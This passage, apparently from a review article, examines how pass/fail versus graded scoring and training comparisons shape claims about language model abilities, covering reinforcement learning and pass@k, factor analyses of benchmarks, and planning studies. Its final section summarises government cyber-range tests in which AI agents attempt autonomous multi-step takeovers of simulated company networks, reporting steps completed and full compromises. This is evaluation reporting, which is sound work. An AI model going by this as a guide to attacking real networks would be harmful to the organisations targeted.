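The evidence from real language was weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that tokens of the second kind depend on several skills, though they acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one run per size, so even the sharp drops could have been noise. The idea is still in use. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from it. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025)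 finds that the idea usually underestimates the benefit of more training steps, though it predicts the benefit of more parameters well.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for hidden steps without naming the skills in advance. Training moves a model's weights in many directions at once. Their method, POLCA, estimates how much movement along each direction in a set changed the loss on each example. It then groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

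They tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the positions of the digits but not the skill of carrying a 1. Digits that required carrying made up at most 51% of any of these groups, compared with 97% of the best POLCA group. About 36% of the POLCA groups also showed a sudden change after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

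In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of examples that matched grammatical constructions, although the researchers chose the final labels by hand. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not intervene on the directions they found, so the groups are evidence about when examples improve together but don't prove a shared cause. POLCA is also hard to use on large models because it needs frequently saved copies of the model and a lot of computation.

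A developer who sees only a smooth average loss may conclude that a dataset had a small effect on everything, when the model actually learned one skill from it. The developer could also make the reverse mistake, because a sudden change in one direction may not be a recognisable capability.

### Stable totals and unstable answers

Many results hardly depend on the seed. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, with the largest on a test of only 100 questions. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs on a 32-billion-parameter model gave pass rates on coding problems with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points.

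This does not rule out clusters at a moment of sudden improvement. All ten of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models still scored close to chance on standard MMLU questions when training ended. A 13-billion-parameter model they trained for longer improved suddenly after about 800 billion tokens, in both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer. They trained only one such model, so they could not tell whether the jump would have come at a different point with another seed.

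A sudden gain can also happen at nearly the same time in every run. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, the abrupt change came at around step 230 to 250 with all five seeds. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes a middle case. Models always learned easy tasks before hard ones, but the point at which they learned the hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. In such a case, one run may be enough to establish the order in which models learn tasks, but not the exact timing.

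Models trained with different seeds can have similar total scores but answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds for each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, with two outliers among the 50 runs. But agreement on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two models would choose the same answer on about five questions in eight. An analyst can therefore reliably estimate how a training change affects the total score and still mistake random variation for its effect on a particular question.

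## Models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Developers sometimes release a language model both before and after reinforcement learning. The two versions share the same pretraining, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the later training. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The answer depends partly on how many attempts the tester allows at each problem.

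Most of the dispute concerns problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. During training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight. The program gives a solution 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes the unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes solutions that scored above the average for that problem more probable and those that scored below it less probable. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, the most common method, because every score equals the average.

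### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails one attempt with probability 1 - p and fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 - p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k generated solutions to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k, testers generate more than k solutions to each problem and calculate the share of all possible sets of k that include a correct one. If one of four solutions is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimated pass@2 for that problem is 50%.

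A larger k lowers the success rate that a model needs to count as able to solve a problem:

| Attempts allowed (k) | p needed for a 50% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.069% |

Choosing k is therefore much like choosing a cut-off, with p as the graded score. Suppose a base model (the version before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems with p = 0.05. After training, it solves the first with p = 0.60 and never solves the second. The average over the two problems is:

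| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning made one problem much easier for the model and left it unable to solve the other. As a result, pass@1 rose by 25 percentage points and pass@100 fell by 49. A tester who looks at pass@1 will credit reinforcement learning with the gain, while one who looks at pass@100 will see the loss and credit pretraining with whatever the model can do.

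Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found a real pair of problems like this. A base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved each of two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After long reinforcement learning, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

### The case for crediting pretraining

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and problems that include images, typically with 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem.

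The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had not.

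Longer training widened the gap. The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained model. For two AIME problems, they also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely ones. A distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did better than the base model at every k they tested.

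Some trained models still outperformed their base models at large k. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at pass@256 on the MATH500 benchmark.

Some of the crossings may also be noise. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang devised a test that requires good evidence both that the trained model leads at low k and that it trails at higher k, and applied it to nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. One model passed narrowly, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests.

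The limit on answer length also affects the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit in 31% of its attempts and its trained version in 12%, and the base model never overtook the trained one. The base model did overtake it when the limit was about 32,000 tokens. Yang then used the higher limit on 1,060 problems that were new to the models, and two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at large k, but two with 7 billion did not.

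In a more controlled experiment, Yang trained several versions of one base model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after about 180 to 230 attempts per problem, although only one of these crossings was statistically significant. After 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model. A version fine-tuned on written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems by the end.

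### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts may have done so by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on five benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under ordinary pass@k, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up with the trained model. Under the stricter rule, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The 2025 problems are better evidence because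 they were published after the base model's training data ended. The trained model had a slight advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva.

Another language model judged the reasoning, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They had the model check each solution several times, and the result on the AIME problems held even when they counted reasoning as correct only if every check approved it.

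Luck can't explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning on school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 of these and produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also caught up on coding problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests.

### Longer training and different training

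Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied to the sceptics in 2025 with ProRL, a model that received much longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported that the range of problems ProRL could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but levelled off on others.

ProRL is also the trained model in Yang's pair of AIME problems. On the 1,060 new mathematics problems, it raised pass@1 from 60% to 72%, but it fell behind its base model somewhere between k = 12 and k = 63 and trailed by 2 points at k = 128. On two sets of coding problems, Yang found no significant loss when answers could run to about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, which cut short most of its answers, ProRL was significantly behind its base model at every k up to 64. Longer training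 did not prevent the loss on competition mathematics, but these results don't refute what ProRL's developers reported for other tasks.

Training a model for longer on the same problems can further lower its pass@k at large k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems and tested on two harder benchmarks. Between the 5th and 20th time through the training problems, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

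Chen, Zheng and colleagues base their explanation on the formula. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, p is roughly 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, including on other problems. To test this, they trained only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight. Their method penalises wrong solutions even when every attempt in the group fails, so the model learned what to avoid. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

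Ordinary reinforcement learning made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it made a larger number of others unsolvable. The fall in pass@256 is therefore the net result of these gains and losses.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to lower success rates on some problems. Suppose a model has two strategies, and each solves some problems that the other can't. The probabilities of using them must sum to 1, so training that makes one more common makes the other rarer. The paper proves that when every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, pass@1 can rise without lowering the success rate on any problem. The proof assumes that reinforcement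 learning only changes how often existing strategies are used, so it doesn't show whether training ever creates a new one.

### New skills from old ones

A new ability might be a new combination of skills that the base model already has. Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by teaching models to apply functions such as f and g separately, but never one after the other. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to work out f(g(x)), and what they learned carried over to new settings. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models became good at separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning but usually failed problems that needed two of them together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could chain two sub-problems learned to chain three to five through reinforcement learning, but only if it had seen two-part examples beforehand.

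*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for such conflicting results. Three small models learned to perform each of two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly. One operation moves the first digit to the end (48213 becomes 82134), and the other adds 3 to the first digit (48213 becomes 78213). None of the models solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two operations, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

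Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the models but raised the third's average pass@1 from 0 to 48%. Qu found in the third model's training records that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes probably gave it something to learn from, but they did not show in its test score, which was 0 like the others'.

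For one of the models that had not improved, called Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen's developers' base model plus Qu's training gives a clear case of two causes that depend on each other:

| Training added | pass@1 on combined problems |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% |
| 100 worked examples of combinations | 6% |
| Both | 45% |

Equal training changes can seem to reinforce each other merely because of where the pass/fail cut-off lies, but here the examples also made reinforcement learning more effective. A model receives no reward for a problem it never solves, and the examples made the first successes possible. Adding the two separate gains gives an expected 6%, but does not show how much of the remaining 39 points is due to either cause alone.

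Reinforcement learning can fail to teach a rare behaviour partly because the reward is pass/fail. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that produced a desired behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training with a pass/fail reward did not work, but a graded reward that gave credit for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. A developer who tried only the pass/fail reward might have concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach the behaviour.

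Two further studies suggest that the results of reinforcement learning depend on the choice of training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69% right, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied each stage of training separately. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but within the model's reach.

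### Success rates for each problem

A tester who knows p, the probability that a model solves a problem in one attempt, for every problem can calculate pass@k for any k, but can't work out from a single pass@k how p varies between problems. Even the whole pass@k curve can stay the same when the model's abilities change. This happens if a base model solves problem A with p = 0.6 and never solves problem B, and training reverses the two. The tester would have to compare results on each problem before and after training to see that the model had gained one ability and lost another.

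Yang's comparison is more detailed than either side's summary. Training improved results on most hard problems, and the losses at large k came from a small minority. Across 1,060 new mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, the base model solved 33 that ProRL never did, and ProRL solved about 11 that the base model never did. On those 33, ProRL tended to repeat the same wrong answer and rarely ran out of room to finish.

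Some of the 33 cases may be due to chance, because a model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of failing 128 times in a row. But chance can't explain the AIME problem that went from 14 successes to none. Yang also took nine problems from an earlier test that ProRL persistently failed and gave it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model. ProRL still succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

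Success rates for each problem still count lucky guesses unless someone also checks the reasoning. Very low rates are also hard to measure, because pass/fail results then carry little information. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 1.2%. Yang compares rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Both will usually give no successes in 256 attempts, but over 4,096 attempts the first gives a 98% chance of at least one success and the second only 4%. For the same reason, Hu, Liu and colleagues needed up to 100,000 attempts per question to measure small models.

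No finite number of failures can prove that a base model lacked an ability, because language models usually give at least a tiny probability to any text. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how low a success rate the tester treats as zero.

The causal effect of reinforcement learning is the same whether or not we say the model already had the ability. If reinforcement learning raises p, the chance of passing a single attempt, from one in a million to one in two, the model would almost always have failed that attempt without it. Pretraining may have been just as necessary, since the same reinforcement learning might have had no effect on a weaker pretrained model.

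## Statistical comparisons across many models

Few published pairs of models differ in only one stage of training, but developers have released thousands of models that differ in many ways at once. Researchers use these models' test scores to infer which skills the scores reflect, and sometimes whether one skill causes another. The scores are usually graded even though each answer is marked right or wrong, because averaging many answers gives each model a percentage on each test.

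### Factors behind correlated scores

Factor analysis explains the correlations between tests by a few unobserved factors. With one factor and standardised scores, the model is

score = loading × factor + error

In a one-factor model, a test's loading measures how strongly the test reflects the factor, and the errors on different tests are unrelated. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, their loadings must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With several factors, the analyst also has to choose a rotation of the axes, which affects what each factor seems to mean.

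*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, covered 29 language models and 27 tasks. Three factors, labelled comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%), accounted for 82% of the variation in scores.

The factors' names are only approximate. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a slightly higher loading on the reasoning factor than a set of school mathematics problems, while two tests of deductive reasoning had low loadings on it. The factor model also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small number of language models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced similar groups of tasks.

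They then compared the factors with properties of the models. Size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and about 0.5 with each of the other factors. Instruction tuning, further training to follow instructions, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and -0.50 with language modelling. They suggest that a change to a model might improve one ability and impair another. However, only eight of the 29 models had instruction tuning, and these came from three developers, so anything else those developers did differently could have produced the same correlations.

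### Model size and construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Scores on two mathematics tests should therefore correlate closely with each other, and less closely with scores on a history quiz. If every test correlates equally with every other, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this idea to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The data were average scores on 19 sets of 146 to 750 questions each from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

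In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the factors explained, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then used a statistical model that let size influence the abilities directly and stretched the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores often follow as models grow. With these changes, two factors of similar importance (41% and 36%) replaced the dominant one. Kearns concludes that the "general ability" in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size.

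Kearns's own results cast doubt on that explanation. An analysis that stretched the scores but left out size produced nearly the same factors, with shares of 41% and 37%. The change of scale, not the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which means that the number of important abilities an analyst finds can depend on the units of the scores. The correlations between the 19 scores are better evidence about size. They averaged 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what size could predict, so size explains some of what the scores have in common but leaves much of it unexplained.

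Kearns calls size an upstream cause of ability when motivating the model, but warns that "there is no rigorous basis on which I can claim causality". Kearns only observed existing models and recommends interventions inside models to test causal claims.

### From factors to arrows

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, do make causal claims from leaderboard scores. They used over 1,500 models and six benchmarks:

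- BIG-Bench Hard
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- GPQA, which has difficult science questions
- MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions
- the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

Most models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and the base model affects everything its descendants can do. Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B scored 36% on IFEval and 29% on MATH, while Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 12% and 5%. In a pooled sample of their descendants, instruction-following and mathematics would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Jin and colleagues therefore analysed the descendants of each base model separately and looked for a structure the groups shared.

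They assume that three capabilities, z₁, z₂ and z₃, determine the six scores through fixed weights:

x = Gz

Here x is the list of a model's six scores, z is the list of its three capabilities, and G is a table of weights that is the same for every base model. The capabilities can affect one another, but only in one order:

z₁ = e₁
z₂ = w₂₁z₁ + e₂
z₃ = w₃₁z₁ + w₃₂z₂ + e₃

Each e term is a separate influence, such as a difference in fine-tuning, that directly affects only one capability. The sizes of the e terms and the weights w can differ between base models.

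The method starts with independent component analysis, which searches for combinations of the scores that vary independently. This gives three sources of variation for each base model. The method then searches for three capabilities, z₁, z₂ and z₃, defined the same way for every base model, such that z₁ depends on one source, z₂ on up to two and z₃ on up to three. It tries the possible orders and keeps the one that comes closest to satisfying the assumption of independence.

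The resulting order is general problem-solving, then instruction-following, then mathematics. Each name is based on the benchmark that the capability matched best (BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval and MATH, respectively).

### Assumptions behind the arrows

The scores alone do not give the arrows a direction. The method also needs the following assumptions:

- The same weights connect capabilities to scores for every base model.
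- Influences on different capabilities are independent of each other.
- Those influences do not follow bell curves, because independent component analysis could not otherwise separate them.
- The capabilities affect each other in the same order for every base model, without loops.
- The base models differ enough in how strongly the capabilities affect each other and in how much each one varies.

Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. A developer with good fine-tuning data may improve both instruction-following and mathematics, so the two influences would have a common cause even among models fine-tuned from the same base model. Jin and colleagues allow for small violations and measure them, but a small measured violation doesn't rule out a common cause.

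The structure also did not hold for every base model. Five of the eight most common base models showed similar patterns of scores. The researchers dropped one of those five because the other four fitted better without it, and they limit their causal conclusions to those four.

Even if every assumption holds, the size of an arrow is partly a matter of choice. The data determine z₂ only up to the addition of some multiple of z₁. Subtracting 1.52 times z₁ from z₂, and adjusting the other weights to match, would give exactly the same scores but different arrows from problem-solving to instruction-following:

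| Base model | Reported weight | Weight after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | 0.18 |

This subtraction removes the arrow from problem-solving to instruction-following for Llama-3.1-8B. No subtraction of this kind can remove it for all four base models at once, so the scores show that the models differ, but not how much problem-solving contributes to instruction-following in any one of them.

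Jin and colleagues also tried an intervention. They fine-tuned base models on IFEval and checked whether mathematics improved:

| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% to 50% | 5% to 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% to 50% | 23% to 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% to 55% | 29% to 32% |

Scores on BIG-Bench Hard rose by only one to three points, which fits the claim that instruction-following does not affect general problem-solving. Mathematics scores rose for the two Qwen models but not for Llama-3-8B, which had gained the most on IFEval. Training on IFEval may have improved Llama-3-8B's performance on that test more than its ability to follow instructions. Jin and colleagues suggest that mathematics scores depend partly on giving answers in the correct format, so the Qwen models may have gained marks on MATH without getting better at mathematics.

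### One pass or fail per benchmark

Item-level scoring did not prevent any of these analyses, but a test-level pass mark on each benchmark would have done serious damage.

If six benchmarks were scored pass/fail, a model's results could form only 64 patterns, and the correlations between benchmarks would shrink. On some benchmarks, every model might get the same result. The instruction-tuned descendants of Llama-3-8B averaged 11% on MATH, so with a pass mark of 50% nearly all of them would probably fail, and the results would contain almost no information about what affects their mathematical ability.

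Jin and colleagues' method would have a further problem because it depends on the shapes of the distributions, and the shape of a pass/fail distribution is determined entirely by the pass rate. If 10% of models pass, the results have a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of 2.67, whatever the original scores looked like. Moving the pass mark would change the skewness even if the models stayed the same. The correction by Sun and colleagues can recover correlations from pass/fail data, but not the shapes of the original distributions.

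### Two planning abilities in right-or-wrong answers

Separate marks for each question can also provide evidence about skills without averaging. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,040 planning questions of eight types, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. Most models answered under three conditions: directly, after written reasoning, and with files for notes.

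The researchers concluded that planning needs two abilities. Operational reasoning means working out which actions are possible now and what they would change. Structural enumeration means working out which situations can ever arise and which ones every successful plan must pass through. In their preferred model, the chance of a right answer is the product of two chances, one for each ability:

P = P₁ × P₂

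If P₁ is 0.9 and P₂ is 0.2, the model answers correctly 18% of the time. Raising P₁ to 0.99 increases this to only about 20%. A training change could therefore greatly improve operational reasoning but barely affect the score on questions that are hard because P₂ is low.

The statistical case for two abilities is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues chose between models partly by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily in larger samples. Their published values correspond to a sample size of nine. With a sample size of ten or more, the criterion would favour a single ability for the same fits. They also report that a model that adds the two abilities together did little better than a single-ability model. But they gave both abilities equal weight on every question, so only the sum mattered and the two models were in effect the same. The two-ability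 model did predict held-out answers slightly better, with 86.1% correct compared with 84.7%.

An intervention gives better evidence. On questions about which facts could ever become true, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% correctly after ordinary written reasoning and 70% correctly when given a complete, verified list of the situations that could arise. Irrelevant text of similar length made no difference, and a list that supported a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points compared with no list. The correct list raised the model's estimated structural ability but did not clearly change its operational ability.

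However, the list hardly helped with the other two types of structural question. Accuracy fell from 54% to 52% on one and rose from 7% to 10% on the other, so the change in estimated ability may come mainly from the remaining type.

Larger models had much higher operational ability but about the same structural ability. Huang and colleagues warn that this is not a causal estimate, since the models differ in more than size. The scoring may also partly explain why structural ability was similar across model sizes. On one type of structural question, models got only about 3% of answers right, which makes differences between them hard to see. On a yes/no version of those questions, they got 63% right after written reasoning, though guessing would give 50%.

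### Supplying the earlier steps

The same kind of intervention works for a whole sequence of skills, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, who put answers to earlier steps into the prompt. The results below are averages over their 12 models for steps that depend on earlier ones:

| Type of step | Without help | With correct earlier answers | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about 51% |
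| Spatial | 56% | 67% | about 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | about 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

More than half of the models' errors in reasoning (the cognitive steps) came from mistakes earlier in the task. When the earlier answers were correct, the models did better on reasoning than on spatial or temporal steps, even though reasoning appeared to be their greatest weakness in the scores without help.

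Pass/fail scores were again enough, because the researchers controlled the supposed cause. Scores from unassisted attempts alone would not show whether a model that failed both an early step and the final one failed the final step because of the early one or could do neither.

Supplying only the most useful earlier answer gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. That figure may be somewhat high if the researchers used the same results to pick the most useful step and to measure its gain. The lowest-scoring step was often not the most useful one to fix. In tasks with many interdependent steps, supplying its answer gave only 36% of the full gain, compared with 76% for the most useful step.

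When the researchers supplied a correct answer about a position in the image, they also drew it there, for example as a box around an object. Some of the improvement may come from the drawing, which could make the image easier to interpret. Wrong answers appeared only as text, so a comparison of correct with wrong answers can change both the correctness of the answer and the presence of a drawing.

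### The case for a binary gate

A pass/fail rule may be the right choice if a single mistake makes a whole piece of work useless. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) makes this argument about professional work. One of the benchmark's 223 tasks is to write an improvement plan for a difficult employee who once sued a former employer for wrongful dismissal. A plan with vague, subjective goals could help the employee win another lawsuit, however good the rest of it is.

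Each task has 15 yes/no criteria, and another language model judges whether an answer meets them. Five are mandatory. An answer that fails any of these gets 0, and any other answer gets

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares it meets of five criteria for thoroughness and five for excellence. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed this gate on 27.9% of tasks.

The eight models that Maloo analysed most closely all averaged between 76.6% and 84.1% on the tasks they passed. Maloo concludes that the gate isolates a binary capability, recognising what kind of problem the task presents. On this view, once the leading models recognise the problem, they do the rest of the task about equally well.

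The similar scores are weak evidence for this because every passed task starts with 40 points, which compresses the differences. Without those points, the models earned between 61% and 74% of the remaining points, a range of about 12 percentage points instead of 7.5.

Looking only at passed tasks selects answers that are already good. Suppose models have no separate ability to recognise problems, and the quality of their work alone determines whether they pass. Suppose also that this quality follows a bell curve for each of two models, which pass 28% and 14% of tasks. Their average quality then differs by half a standard deviation over all tasks, but by only about a tenth of a standard deviation over the tasks they pass. Their scores on passed tasks would look similar even though one model did better work overall.

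Maloo also compares the two leading models on the 26 tasks that both passed, where they averaged 81.6% and 81.9%. The tasks are the same for both models, but the comparison still includes only answers that passed.

A gate with five mandatory criteria can also exaggerate small differences between models, much as exact match does on a long answer. A model that met each criterion independently 78% of the time would pass about 29% of tasks, while one that met each 67% of the time would pass about 14%. A modest advantage on every criterion could therefore double the number of passes. The number of criteria that each failed answer met would help to show whether failures were near misses, but the gate scores every failed answer 0.

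Failed answers provide better evidence for Maloo's view. Claude Opus 4.6 met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness on tasks where it failed the gate. On tasks it passed, it earned about 71% of the optional points, judging by its average score. The difference in thoroughness may be larger, because the 71% also includes the criteria for excellence, which are probably harder. Still, many failed answers were thorough, so the gate does not simply measure thoroughness.

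Maloo proposes testing the explanation directly by giving the models the same tasks with a hint about the kind of problem. If pass rates rose sharply, failure to recognise the problem would be the likely cause; otherwise, the models probably couldn't do the work even after recognising it. Pass/fail scoring would be enough to distinguish these two causes, provided the hint did not give away the answers to the mandatory criteria.

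## Test records for dangerous capabilities

People who test models for dangerous capabilities can rarely change one part of the training and measure the result. They may have a finished model for only a few days before its release, can run perhaps ten attempts at a long test, and usually learn little about how the developer trained it. Some of the most detailed public records come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models on cyber ranges. These are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help.

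### Two records of one network

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* added a newer Anthropic model in April 2026. We can score each attempt by how many steps the model completed or only by whether it finished. The token budget in the table is the most tokens a model could use in one attempt.

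| Model | Token budget | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Step counts rose almost sixfold before any model finished. The last column doesn't show this rise, so on its own it makes it look as if models made no progress for eighteen months and then learned to take over networks. Bigger token budgets can't explain the rise, because each generation of models also beat the one before it at the same budget.

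The number of complete runs is weak evidence even about Mythos Preview. If it and Opus 4.6 had the same true chance of finishing, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 0 would occur about one time in five. The six-step difference is somewhat better evidence, at roughly twice its standard error if both models' runs varied equally, but ten runs is still a small sample.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally likely to finish, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than one time in three. But the later Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

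### Where the runs stopped

Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 to give the overall average of 22. That average therefore doesn't show how far a typical run got. No run by any of the seven earlier models got beyond 22 steps. If the same was true of the ten Opus 4.6 runs in the table, the three completed runs account for at least half of Mythos Preview's extra steps over Opus 4.6.

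The step counts also let us check whether many small, equal improvements could explain the completions. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that a run ends at the first failure, and that steps are independent, as in the argument about exact match on long answers:

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.7 | almost none |
| 91.2% | 9.8 | 5% |
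| 95.4% | 16 | 22% |
| 97.6% | 22 | 46% |

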